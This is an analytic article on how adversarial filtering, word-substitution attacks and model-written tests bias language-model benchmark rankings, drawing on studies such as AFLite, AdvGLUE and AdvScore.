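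B's 60% is its score on questions chosen for difficulty. B failed 20% of the whole pool, so the score doesn't mean that it fails at the task 40% of the time. *Humanity's Last Exam* states that the low scores on the exam are partly by design. A headline that reports such a score as a model's level of knowledge leaves that out. Publishing the easier questions too, as Clark and colleagues did with ARC, lets readers work out the score on the whole pool as well as on the difficult questions.

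The hardest condition to meet is that nobody uses the scores to compare models, because people will do so once a benchmark has a leaderboard. Even a modest claim like "the new model improves on A" is a comparison, and in the worked example it would be true of every other model in the table, including the weaker one.

### Waiting for a newer model

Kazemi and colleagues expected the unfairness on their benchmark to disappear once newer versions of the reference models came out. ARC gives some support for this. Its filter penalized a 2018 search program, but nobody now compares that program with language models, so the penalty no longer makes any comparison unfair.

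The successor to a modern model is often from the same family. Suppose a new member of A's family and a new member of B's family each fail 100 of the 1,000 questions, half as many as before, and the share of their errors that falls among A's old failures stays at 75% for A's family and 40% for B's. Then the new A model fails 75 of the 200 filtered questions and scores 62.5%, while the new B model fails 40 and scores 80%. The gap halves from 35 points to 17.5 because both models make fewer errors, but it would disappear only if they made none or if the new A model stopped inheriting its family's mistakes. The reply therefore holds only if successors differ from the reference model about as much as their rivals do. A new version trained from scratch on new data might meet that condition, but a further round of training on the same base probably wouldn't.

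The other two problems remain however old the reference model is. The test still omits skills that the reference model had mastered, and a newer model may lack them. The wrong answer keys also remain, and as models get better at the sound questions, these keys account for a growing share of the points the models lose.

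## Experiments that change the reference model and compare rankings

The arithmetic predicts that a filtered test will rank models differently depending on the reference model. To check this, a researcher can keep the candidate pool and the models being ranked the same, change the reference model, and compare the rankings. Phang and colleagues did this with 18 pretrained models, using each in turn as the reference model.

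### Eighteen reference models in turn

The models included versions of BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, and had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The team used four datasets: SNLI; MNLI, a similar inference dataset with a wider range of sources; and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, two multiple-choice tests of everyday common sense.

They filtered with AFLite, but trained its simple classifiers on separate training data instead of the items being filtered. They then removed every test item that those classifiers predicted correctly often enough. With most reference models, the first round removed more than half of the test set.

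Each pretrained model was fine-tuned twice. One version, fine-tuned on a small part of the training data, supplied the representations for the filter. The other, fine-tuned separately on all of the training data, was evaluated on the filtered tests. Because the evaluated version wasn't used to select the test examples, chance errors in the filtering version's fine-tuning run can't explain much of a low score here.

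Filtering lowered scores in almost every case, and stronger reference models generally lowered them further. On the full MNLI test, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the large version of DeBERTa v3, the strongest of the 18 models, none scored above 45%, where guessing gives about 33%. Scores fell less on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed far above chance even under the strongest filter. Phang and colleagues suspected that these two tests were already harder before filtering, so the simple classifiers found fewer easy items to remove.

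On three of the datasets, though, a few of the weakest models did slightly better as the reference model got stronger, possibly because weak models rely on crude rules of thumb. Filtering with a weak reference model keeps the items that break those rules, and other weak models do worse than guessing on them. A stronger reference model gets those items right, so the filter removes them.

The models' ranking changed with the reference model on all four datasets. Stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but on MNLI and SNLI the ranking no longer followed model strength under the strongest filters.

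Phang and colleagues also compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after filtering by a reference model with the same pretrained base. A neutral filter would not have changed the rank. Nearly every model fell, typically by several places. The exceptions were the weakest models, which kept their rank because they were already at the bottom.

### Could it just be noise?

According to the paper, the rankings are unstable because a strong filter leaves mostly items that no model can answer reliably, so the models end up close to guessing and their order becomes partly random. On MNLI and SNLI, scores under the strongest filters converged to between 35% and 45%. Eighteen models spread evenly over that range would be about 0.6 points apart, while the standard error of a score near 40% would be about 1.5 points on a test of, for example, 1,000 items. Some of the ranks were fragile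 even before filtering, since the top five models on the full SNLI test scored between 92.6% and 93.1%.

Noise probably explains much of the reshuffling, but it doesn't explain why models fell, and none rose, when the filter used their own base. When one model loses a place in a ranking, another gains one, so if the order were random, models near the top would tend to fall and models near the bottom would tend to rise, whichever model did the filtering.

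These rank changes could also occur because models of similar ability fail on similar items. A reference model would then lower the scores of models about as strong as itself, and each model would drop in rank under its own filter even if its pretrained base had no effect. Comparing a model's rank under its own filter with its rank under a filter that uses an equally strong reference model with a different base would help separate the two explanations.

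Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, did something similar on a small scale by leaving one model, ALBERT, out of the filter. They were extending a test for social bias in which the right answer is always "neutral", because the premise never justifies the generalisation about a group. They filtered with the other three models, keeping an item if at least one of them got it wrong. The average accuracy of all four models fell from roughly 95% on the original test to 57.5% on the new one. ALBERT scored 68.9% on the new test. Of the filtering models, RoBERTa scored close to that and ELECTRA scored 33.8%.

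Much of the added difficulty therefore carried over to a model that the builders had not used. Being used in the filtering seems to have lowered RoBERTa's score only a little and ELECTRA's a great deal. ELECTRA had been the weakest of the four on the original test, and the builders kept an item if any reference model got it wrong, so ELECTRA's errors probably accounted for a large share of the items. Filtering against several reference models doesn't necessarily penalize them equally.

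### Items on which people disagree

AFLite also tended to keep the items that people had disagreed on. Each test item in MNLI and SNLI has labels from five crowd workers, and the official label is one that at least three of them chose. Phang and colleagues found high agreement among the workers on items that the filter removed in its first round, whichever reference model they used. Agreement was lower on the items that survived, and it fell further as the reference model got stronger. Stronger reference models did not consistently leave smaller tests on these two datasets, so keeping fewer items does not fully explain the drop in agreement.

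When three workers choose "neutral" and two choose "entailment", the answer key records only "neutral". A model that answers "entailment" gets no credit, although two of the five workers gave the same answer. A worker picked at random from the five would score 60% on items like this. If a filtered test contains many of them, the ranking of strong models depends partly on which models happen to match narrow majorities.

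The votes alone don't show whether such items are flawed, or how. Some may be hard enough that careless people slip, some may be ambiguous, and others may have the wrong label. The result fits the earlier prediction that better reference models concentrate answer-key errors, but a split vote doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Phang and colleagues proposed collecting more labels for contentious items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers, which accuracy against a majority vote ignores. They also noted that combining several reference models would not solve this problem, because the filter favoured low-agreement items with all of them.

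### Tests written against a live model

To study model-in-the-loop writing, Phang and colleagues used existing datasets, because paying people to write against 18 models would have been very expensive. They trained their models on MNLI and SNLI, then tested them on Adversarial NLI. On round 1, about half scored at chance, while the stronger ones did significantly better. On rounds 2 and 3, most scored at chance, apart from the largest DeBERTa models. RoBERTa-Large, the kind of model that writers had faced in those rounds, scored markedly below chance.

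The RoBERTa tested here came from a different training run from the models the writers had faced, and unlike some of those, it had not trained on earlier rounds of adversarial data. It still got many of the same items wrong and scored well below chance, while most other models scored near chance. A model scores that low only if it systematically picks particular wrong answers. This result is better evidence than the AFLite rankings that sharing a pretrained base matters, and not just having similar ability.

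The other dataset was AdversarialQA, in which a model reads a passage and finds the answer to a question in it. Its three sets of questions were each written to fool a different reference model: BiDAF (an older reading model), BERT-Large or RoBERTa-Large. All models tended to do worse on the sets written against stronger reference models, and there were signs of an extra penalty for the reference model itself. Stronger models still did relatively better. Only two of the 18 models had been reference models in either dataset, so Phang and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about examples that people write against a live model.

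In a 2022 workshop abstract, Phang and colleagues added TextFooler as a third method. They reported that all three could produce harder tests and that rankings could be unstable and highly sensitive to the choice of reference model. The abstract gives no separate figures for TextFooler.

Nearly all the models in these experiments were small text encoders fine-tuned for a single task, and the study did not include GPT-3 or other generative models. Current language models are usually tested without task-specific fine-tuning, and benchmark builders often filter on the models' answers instead of running AFLite on their representations. Filtering on answers should, if anything, make the test depend more on the reference model, but the size of the penalty in 2021 is weak evidence of its size now.

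### Rewording questions against one language model

Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*. They altered 285 MMLU questions without changing the answer options, and gave them to three open-weight models of similar size. Each model served in turn as the reference model. The table shows the results of an ordinary word-replacement attack, which looked only for changes that made the reference model fail.

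| Model tested | Original questions | Altered against Qwen2-7B | Altered against Llama-3.1-8B | Altered against Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 74% | 52% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 60% | 53% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B | 59% | 51% | 53% | 47% |

Every model got its lowest score on the questions altered against it. Qwen came first on the original questions but fell eight points behind Llama on the questions altered against Qwen. Llama was ten points ahead of Mistral on the original questions but level with it on the questions altered against Llama. With this many questions, the standard error of a single score is about three points, so small gaps in the table mean little, but these two shifts are large by comparison.

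Dubrovsky and colleagues called an attack *selective* if the reference model's change in accuracy differed from that of the other models by more than ten points. They say the ordinary attacks had little selectivity, with differences that rarely exceeded five points. But in their own figures, shown in the table above, the reference model lost between 6 and 14 points more than each of the others.

They then made the search selective on purpose, by looking for changes that made the reference model fail while the other two still answered correctly. With Mistral as the reference model, its accuracy fell by 13 points, while Qwen's didn't change and Llama's rose by two. With Qwen as the reference model, Qwen went from 15 points ahead of Mistral to four points behind. (Several other results for this version come only from a set of chemistry questions, so they can't be compared with the original scores.)

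The effect also appeared within model families. A selective attack on Qwen2-7B lowered its score from 74% to 58%, while Qwen2-1.5B rose from 58% to 62%. That attack was designed to spare the smaller model, but an ordinary attack on the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model had a similar effect. The target lost 17 points, while the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions lost eight and three. Unrelated models in the table lost between five and nine. Perturbation may therefore fit the quirks of one model without clearly lowering the scores of related models more than those of unrelated ones.

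These figures need some caution. The ordinary word-replacement attack lowers Qwen2-7B's score by 22 points in one of the paper's tables and by five in another, with no explanation. The selective results show what someone could deliberately do to a rival model, which matters for leaderboard security, but they aren't an estimate of what happens by accident. The ordinary attack is closer to what an honest benchmark builder would do.

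In another experiment, Dubrovsky and colleagues trained a separate model to paraphrase questions so that Qwen2.5-7B would do better. In the final round, Qwen gained five points, while Llama lost 16.

### When a model writes the test

Language models now write whole tests, and the bias in these tests usually favours the model that wrote them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, had seven models write tests and then answer one another's questions. Since some tests were harder than others, they divided each model's score by the average score of a comparison group on the same test. They defined a model's self-bias as this ratio on its own test minus its ratio on an established test with human-checked answers.

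The average self-bias was 0.103 for mathematics and 0.058 for language understanding. Suppose a model matches the group average on the human-checked mathematics test, and the group averages 60% on the mathematics test that model wrote. A self-bias of 0.103 then means the model scores about 66% on its own test.

Yuan and colleagues estimated the contributions of three possible causes:

| Cause | Mathematics | Language understanding |
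|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of question topics | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style of writing | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The causes overlap, so the estimates add up to more than the total self-bias. But wrong answers in the key are clearly the largest cause. To measure their effect, the team kept human-written questions and had each model write only the answers. Models often repeated their own mistakes when they took the test, and these counted as correct because they matched the key. When OpenAI's o3-mini checked the keys of the mathematics tests, it judged about 12% of the answers wrong.

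The same mistake can help a model on one kind of test and hurt it on another. Suppose model A answers that a certain chemical reaction gives off heat, while model B correctly answers that it absorbs heat. If A writes the question and the answer key, A gets the point and B doesn't. If a chemist writes the question with the correct key, and the test's builder keeps only the questions A gets wrong, this question stays in and B gets the point instead. Both tests partly measure how similar other models are to A. Similarity raises a model's score on the test A wrote and lowers it on the filtered one.

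A model that writes test items can also avoid its own weaknesses. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied this in translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, in which models are less proficient. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that wrote a text also judged its translations.

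Each model ranked itself first, giving itself an average rank between 1.1 and 1.2, where 1 is the best possible, while the other two models ranked it between 1.5 and 1.8. Some of this gap came from the judging. When a separate translation metric scored the results, each model's advantage on the texts it wrote, relative to the ranks the other two gave it, fell from 0.26 to 0.12 of a place for Gemini, from 0.29 to 0.24 for GPT-4.1, and from 0.55 to 0.09 for Claude. Only this smaller advantage can come from the texts themselves.

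When a model had to supply an English translation along with each text it wrote, it produced texts that were easier for it to translate. Gemini's error score on Bemba, for example, fell from 8.5 to 2.7. The models seem to have written texts that they could translate, which is almost the reverse of adversarial filtering.

Some self-bias remained when the models wrote only the source texts. Xu and colleagues attribute it to narrow and repetitive writing. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba heavily repeated the same short phrases, and each model translated its own garbled texts better than its rivals translated them. The bias was much smaller when the models wrote in English, where their writing was more varied. However, models score almost perfectly on translation between widely used languages, which makes any bias there hard to detect. The study also included only three models,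 so it compared each model's ranking of itself with rankings from just two rivals, which had their own biases.

Pooling tests from several writers reduces the problem, as expected if each writer's tests favour that writer. In the mathematics experiments by Yuan and colleagues, pooling lowered the average self-bias from 0.100 to 0.022, after other corrections had already reduced it slightly.

Some builders combine writing and filtering. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a question about a flaw in a text, another checks it, and a third tries to answer it. If the third succeeds, the first makes the question harder, and this repeats until the third fails or the procedure reaches a limit. The team built four tests this way, each using models from a single family in all the roles.

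This procedure largely removes the main advantage a model family gets from writing the test. If the answering model repeats its family's mistake and matches a wrong answer key, the procedure counts the question as solved and replaces it with a harder one. The family may still benefit from familiar topics and style, but selecting questions that its model fails works against it. These two effects could roughly cancel out, so the test might show no net bias towards or against its builder's family even if both were large.

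### How much current models' errors overlap

The penalty for other models depends on error overlap, which Kim and colleagues did not measure directly. But their results show that developer names don't reliably indicate which models are related. On one leaderboard, other things being equal, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often, and models with the same base architecture 7.6 points more often. On the other leaderboard, sharing a company added only 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation rise in either model's accuracy added about 5.5.

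Google's text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3, a model from the company Writer, stood out among the pairs. Both missed about 22% of all questions, and on those they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A benchmark builder who filtered questions against one and treated the other as independent would have penalized both almost equally.

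*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to what a benchmark builder needs. Of all pairs of attempts in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer. This share rises when the models fail on the same questions more often or when their wrong answers match more often. The paper also corrects for wrong options that attract most models.

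*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) provides more direct evidence from models judging which of two answers is better. On the RewardBench dataset, the correlation between the errors of leading judges from different companies was 0.42. Among Gemini judges it was 0.40, so sharing a developer made no visible difference. Between leading judges and open-weight ones, it was only 0.07.

These correlations can be converted into scores on a filtered test. Let e₁ and e₂ be the two models' error rates and r the correlation between their errors. Then

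P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

and dividing by e₁, the reference model's error rate, gives its error overlap with the other model. Suppose the reference model and a leading rival both fail on 10% of the pool. With r at 0.42, the overlap is 48%, so the rival scores 52% on the filtered test. Now take an open-weight model that fails on 25% of the pool. With r at 0.07, the overlap is 34%, and it scores 66%. It finishes 14 points ahead of the leading rival even though it makes two and a half times as many errors.

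The error rates here are invented, and the correlations come from a single dataset. On a second dataset, about safety, the Gemini judges shared errors with one another about as much as the open-weight judges did. Wrong labels could also produce the pattern on RewardBench, since good judges would all "fail" on the same mislabeled pairs, and the experiment doesn't identify the cause. Still, the calculation shows that filtering could penalize leading models in general, not just the reference model's own family.

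*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports much higher error correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. But a forecasting error is the difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If three sensible forecasters each give an event a 10% chance and it happens, all three have a large error in the same direction. These figures therefore can't be used in the formula above, which is for answers that are either right or wrong.

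Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together, which matters for strict filters. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that a group of 15 leading models all failed on 3.3% of questions from a mix of largely saturated tests, and on 3.0% of questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Both rates were far higher than the average correlation between pairs predicted, and the gap remained with only one model per company. The estimates are rough because they rest on 16 and 6 questions, respectively.

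If every model fails on the same 3% of a pool and the reference model fails on 10% in total, those shared failures make up 30% of the filtered test. If the reference model fails on only 5%, they make up 60%. These questions lower all scores equally and can't change the ranking, but they leave fewer questions to separate the models. This may be part of why scores bunched together under the strongest filters in the experiment by Phang and colleagues.

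These universal failures may be more common on harder tests. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all failed the same six of 46 questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It lists shared misconceptions and flawed questions among the possible causes, but the sample is too small to distinguish between these causes.

Using a majority vote as the reference would not avoid the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. So on at least 6.2% of the questions, the vote was wrong and the best model was right. On a test made only of questions the vote got wrong, the best model would score at least 39%, while models that usually agree with the majority would score much lower.

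### A benchmark whose rankings stayed stable

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAB, a set of about 400 questions meant to draw out social bias in chatbots. One question asks for an email proposing how to divide a company's shares, and the researchers compare the answers for a male founder with those for a female one. A program repeatedly revised questions and kept those that drew strongly biased answers from one of five models. Human reviewers then removed unsuitable questions.

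A question needed a score of at least 1.8 to enter the benchmark, on a scale where more biased answers score higher. Staab and colleagues varied this threshold from 1.25 to 3 and recalculated the results of nine leading models. Only a few neighbouring models swapped places in the ranking.

This shows that the ranking doesn't depend much on how strict the selection is. But the same five models were used to select the questions at every threshold, so the result doesn't show how different reference models would affect the ranking.

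In a more relevant check, they grouped the questions by the model used to select them and looked for an extra penalty when the tested model came from the same family. They found no significant difference in how often models gave strongly biased answers. Grok 4, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, whose families were not used in the selection, also behaved much like the others.

That is evidence against a large family effect on this benchmark. But the builders took precautions that many others don't, using five reference models from several developers and testing none of them on the finished benchmark. The subject may also have kept the effect small. Stereotypes about men and women are common in the text that all these models learn from, so a question that exposes one in a small Gemini model will often expose it in Claude or Grok as well. There is less reason to expect other models to share a gap in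 one model's knowledge of chemistry.

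## Human studies of whether altered text stays readable and keeps its answer

Models lost points when Dubrovsky and colleagues reworded MMLU questions, but some of that loss may have come from changes that made the questions hard to read or altered their correct answers. A wrong answer to such a question doesn't reveal a weakness in the model, and the only way to find out how often rewording causes these problems is to have people read the altered text.

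### The search for a failure

A perturbation program can only make changes that the experimenter's limits allow. The table shows some invented results under looser and looser limits.

| Allowed change | Altered question | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | Which planet is closest to the Sun? | Answer it |
| A close synonym | Which planet is nearest to the Sun? | Answer it without noticing the change |
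| A loose synonym | Which planet is tightest to the Sun? | Guess what it means |
| Changed characters | Whihc plaent is cl0sset to teh 5un? | Answer it with some effort |
| Any string of word fragments | plan ich est )) clos whi ary sunn | Nothing |

A looser limit allows every text that a stricter one does, so loosening the limits can only help a thorough search find a failure. But closeness is measured with an automatic score, and a low minimum score allows texts that a person would reject.

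The search also tends to pick out texts whose correct answer has changed, because a good model should change its answer on them. Suppose that 1,000 rewordings pass the similarity limit and that 50 of them change the correct answer. A weak model changes its answer on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the 950 harmless ones. The program counts all 135 as successes, although 30% of them have the wrong answer key. A stronger model changes its answer on 48 of the 50 and on only 10 of the harmless ones, so 83% of its 58 apparent failures have the wrong key. Wrong answer keys build up in a filtered pool for the same reason.

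### Tightening the limits

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, studied TextFooler, the synonym-swapping program described earlier, and GeneticAttack, which swaps synonyms using an evolutionary search. They took 100 successful alterations for each combination of program and review dataset. Ten crowd workers saw each altered text beside its original and rated, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 ("agree") that the researchers wanted.

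Earlier studies often asked people how "similar" the two texts were. Morris and colleagues argue that the answers overstate how well the programs preserve meaning, because people call two texts similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning.

In a second task, workers saw short film reviews one at a time and judged whether each was real or computer-altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They flagged 57% of the altered reviews and 19% of the real ones as altered.

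Some alterations plainly changed the correct answer. In one review, TextFooler turned "hardly memorable" into "just memorable", and the model changed its classification from negative to positive. In another, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", which a model could reasonably classify as negative.

Morris and colleagues then looked for similarity limits that people would accept. They asked workers to rate pairs of words, and later pairs of passages, and found the similarity scores at which workers, on average, judged that the meaning was preserved. They raised TextFooler's minimum similarity to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The table shows how often TextFooler could still make BERT fail.

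| Dataset | Attack success, original limits | Attack success, tighter limits | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated |

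The word limit accounted for most of the drop in attack success. When Morris and colleagues removed it and kept the other two limits, success rose back to between 53% and 87%, while removing only the grammar checker added less than two percentage points. The choice of search method mattered far less than the limits. On the short film reviews, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time under the loose limits, compared with 91.1% for TextFooler's. Under the tight limits, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's original paper had reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, and Morris and colleagues traced that advantage to looser limits.

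However, the table probably overstates how many of the original alterations were useless. A benchmark only needs the correct answer to stay the same, and a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly negative. Researchers have to ask people to answer the altered items to find out how often the answer stays the same.

### Nine programs and 378 readers

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, had 378 adults judge reviews that nine word-replacement programs had altered to fool small sentiment models. The reviews were in English and at most 50 words long. Each participant read five altered reviews mixed with five unrelated originals. They labeled each one positive or negative, rated its clarity, and judged whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it.

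| Program | Readers chose the original label | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| All altered texts | 71.9% | 60.3% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.8% | 21.4% |

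The paper reports that readers put 28% of the altered texts in a different class from the original. But they disagreed with the official label on 11% of the unaltered texts, so the programs that altered the texts can't have caused all of the 28%. Damage to about 22% of the texts would explain the difference between the two rates if every damaged text had reversed its sentiment, or about 44% if damaged texts had become so vague that readers could only guess between the two classes.

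For four programs, including TextFooler, readers' accuracy on the altered text did not differ significantly from their accuracy on unaltered text. TextFooler's output was often clumsy enough to make readers suspicious, but they could usually still tell whether the reviewer had liked the film.

By contrast, the texts produced by BAE and CLARE were among the least suspicious, but readers recovered the original label little more often than by chance. Both programs use a language model to find words that fit a gap in the text, and words with opposite meanings can fit the same gap. In "a ___ film", both "dull" and "brilliant" fit. An altered text can therefore read naturally but no longer match its label, and a benchmark builder who checks only for fluency will miss the error.

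Readers found texts with more altered words more suspicious and less clear, but were no more likely to mislabel them. This makes sense for reviews, where changing five nouns may not affect the verdict but replacing "hardly" can reverse it. Capping the number of changed words, a common precaution, therefore does more to keep texts readable than to keep their labels correct.

These results come only from short reviews with two possible labels. Dyrmishi and colleagues also sampled evenly across amounts of alteration, so a benchmark builder who ran the programs without this sampling could get a different share of bad items.

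### The items that AdvGLUE rejected

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) tried to build a reliable benchmark from altered text. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, applies 14 methods to five language tasks from GLUE. Some methods swap words or introduce typos, some rearrange or extend sentences, and some use examples that people wrote.

Most of the machine-altered items went through two automatic filters before anyone read them. The first kept only items that all three reference models (BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models) got wrong. The second limited how far the text could differ from the original, with word-level changes restricted to 15% of the words. Five trained crowd workers then answered each remaining item, which entered the benchmark if at least four of them gave the original label.

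The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the generated items either changed the meaning or misled people. This overstates how often the programs failed in these ways. For word-level changes, the automatic filters removed between 77% and 85% of the items, depending on the task, but many of those were removed only because they didn't fool all three models. The human check removed another 10% to 14% of the total, which was between 53% and 71% of the items people saw, even though the most heavily altered texts had already been removed.

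A strict voting rule would also reject some good items. On unaltered GLUE questions, individual workers were right 80% to 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, fewer than four of five workers would answer correctly on roughly 9% to 25% of unaltered items. That accounts for some of the rejections, but well under half.

In all five tasks, more items failed because the workers disagreed than because they agreed on a new answer. A bad alteration therefore usually made the item ambiguous.

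Typos did less harm than synonyms. People rejected 22% to 54% of the items they saw from TextBugger, which introduces misspellings, and 57% to 78% of those from TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms. Most people who read that a film's force seems to "bybble up" will notice the mistake and know the intended word. A wrong synonym is harder to correct because it is a real word with its own meaning. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept misspelled items when the workers agreed on the answer.

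On the finished benchmark, six standard models averaged between 34% and 61%, compared with 86% to 93% on ordinary GLUE. Because people had checked the machine-altered items, this drop is much better evidence of a weakness than a raw attack success rate. The paper also reports human accuracy of 85% to 92% on these items, but this is less informative because the items were chosen for agreement among at least four of the five workers. Accuracy here means how often a randomly chosen worker agreed with the majority, so it should be at least 80% by design.

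Wang and colleagues also argued that their first filter answers the objection that such tests penalize the reference model. As evidence, they noted that ELECTRA, which they had not used to build the test, averaged 41.7%, below RoBERTa's 50.2%. Their other results give this argument less support. T5, ALBERT and DeBERTa, also not used to build the test, scored between 57% and 61%, although all three had been within about 1.3 points of RoBERTa on ordinary GLUE. BERT, the other reference model, came last in both tests. Human checks can remove broken items, but they can't remove a penalty on the reference model, because RoBERTa may still happen to get a perfectly clear question wrong.

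### Changes that people made for their own reasons

A builder can avoid the search by collecting changes that people have already made. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, did this for reading comprehension tests based on Wikipedia. They kept each question but replaced its passage with a different version from the article's edit history, as long as the listed answers still appeared in the new version. Most of the edits rephrased or expanded the passage, though a few were vandalism.

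The researchers checked the effect on people using 210 edited passages on which at least one of 16 older models had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. Two annotators answered the questions from the edited text, and a third settled disagreements. The annotators judged 86% of the items still valid.

This is higher than the 72% in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 72% is for individual readers choosing between two labels, while the 86% is for majority decisions by annotators who had to find the answer in a passage or recognise that it wasn't there. Wu and colleagues also didn't report how accurate their annotators would have been on the unedited passages. Still, 86% is a good result for items selected because a model failed on them, because such selection favours broken items.

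The drawback of ordinary edits is that they rarely cause failures. Across all the edited passages from SQuAD, the dataset behind those 210 items, none of the 16 models lost more than about 1.5% of its overall score. To get a hard test, Wu and colleagues had to go back to selecting for model failures. They searched for the passages and questions on which the older models did worst, and chose which of the two versions to call the original so as to include as many failures as possible.

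Newer models also did worse on the resulting tests, with GPT-4o falling from 93.2% to 85.9% on one and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the other. In one example, the original passage listed notable University of Chicago graduates in business, including a former Goldman Sachs chief executive. Wikipedia editors then added several more financiers. When asked which Goldman Sachs chief executive had attended the university, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B switched from the right person to one of the new names, a former chief operating officer. A person can easily read the longer list, so this looks like a real failure by the models.

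But invalid items could account for GPT-4o's losses, which are only five to seven points. If invalid items were about as common in these tests as among the 210 items that people checked, about 14% of the questions would have no reliable answer after the edit.

The same caution applies to a larger result in the paper. On DROP, a test that requires counting and arithmetic, the scores of 13 newer models fell by an average of 22% when the passages were changed. The human check covered only SQuAD passages, and an edit that updates a number can easily change the right answer to an arithmetic question, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

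### What a garbled question can measure

Text that is hard to read can still make a useful test, as long as nobody mistakes the result for a score on the original skill. Scanned documents contain misread characters, people make typos on phones, and spammers misspell words to get past filters. To measure how well a model handles such text, a benchmark builder can add similar errors to some questions and report how far the model's score falls.

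Suppose one model answers 90% of a set of science questions correctly, and 60% after a program scrambles the spelling, while a second model scores 80% and 75%. The first model knows more science but copes worse with bad spelling. If the benchmark's builder publishes only the scrambled scores and calls it a science test, the second model looks better at science. Wang and colleagues recommend testing models on both GLUE and AdvGLUE for much the same reason.

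The damaged version of a question should also be tested on people. If most people can still answer it, a model's failure shows that people handle the noise better. If nobody can read it, the official answer is left over from the original question, and the text may no longer support it. A model could still recover the answer from traces that people can't use, which might interest someone studying how models process text, but failing to do so wouldn't show that the model misunderstood the science.

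Security researchers may have other requirements. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a phishing email has to convince a person, so an unreadable one is no threat even if it gets past the filter. In Morris and colleagues' opposite example, people sharing an illegal PDF don't care if the text has obviously been altered to avoid detection, as long as the meaning survives.

### Hard for models, easy for people

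Readability is only a minimum requirement. Many builders of adversarial tests hope for questions that people find easy and models find hard. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose a score for this called AdvScore. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the skill of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same table of right and wrong answers:

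P(correct) = σ(γ(β − θ))

Here β is the test-taker's skill, θ is the question's difficulty, and γ is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. The function σ turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when skill equals difficulty.

For each question, the method estimates the chance that a typical above-average person answers correctly, and subtracts the chance for a typical above-average model. The difference is the margin μ. The full score is

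AdvScore = μ ÷ (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where δ measures how much the estimated chances vary among the most skilled people, as a sign of ambiguity, and κ measures how much the question reveals about skill. If people have a 75% chance and models 58%, μ is 0.17. If neither group can answer a question because it is unreadable, μ is about zero and so is the score, which is what a builder would want.

Sung and colleagues applied the score to four tests, all intended to be difficult for models:

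| Test | Type of question | Margin μ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | Trivia written against live models | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | Trivia written against live models | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | True-or-false claims written to fool players | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | General knowledge questions that combine two facts | −0.12 | −0.21 |

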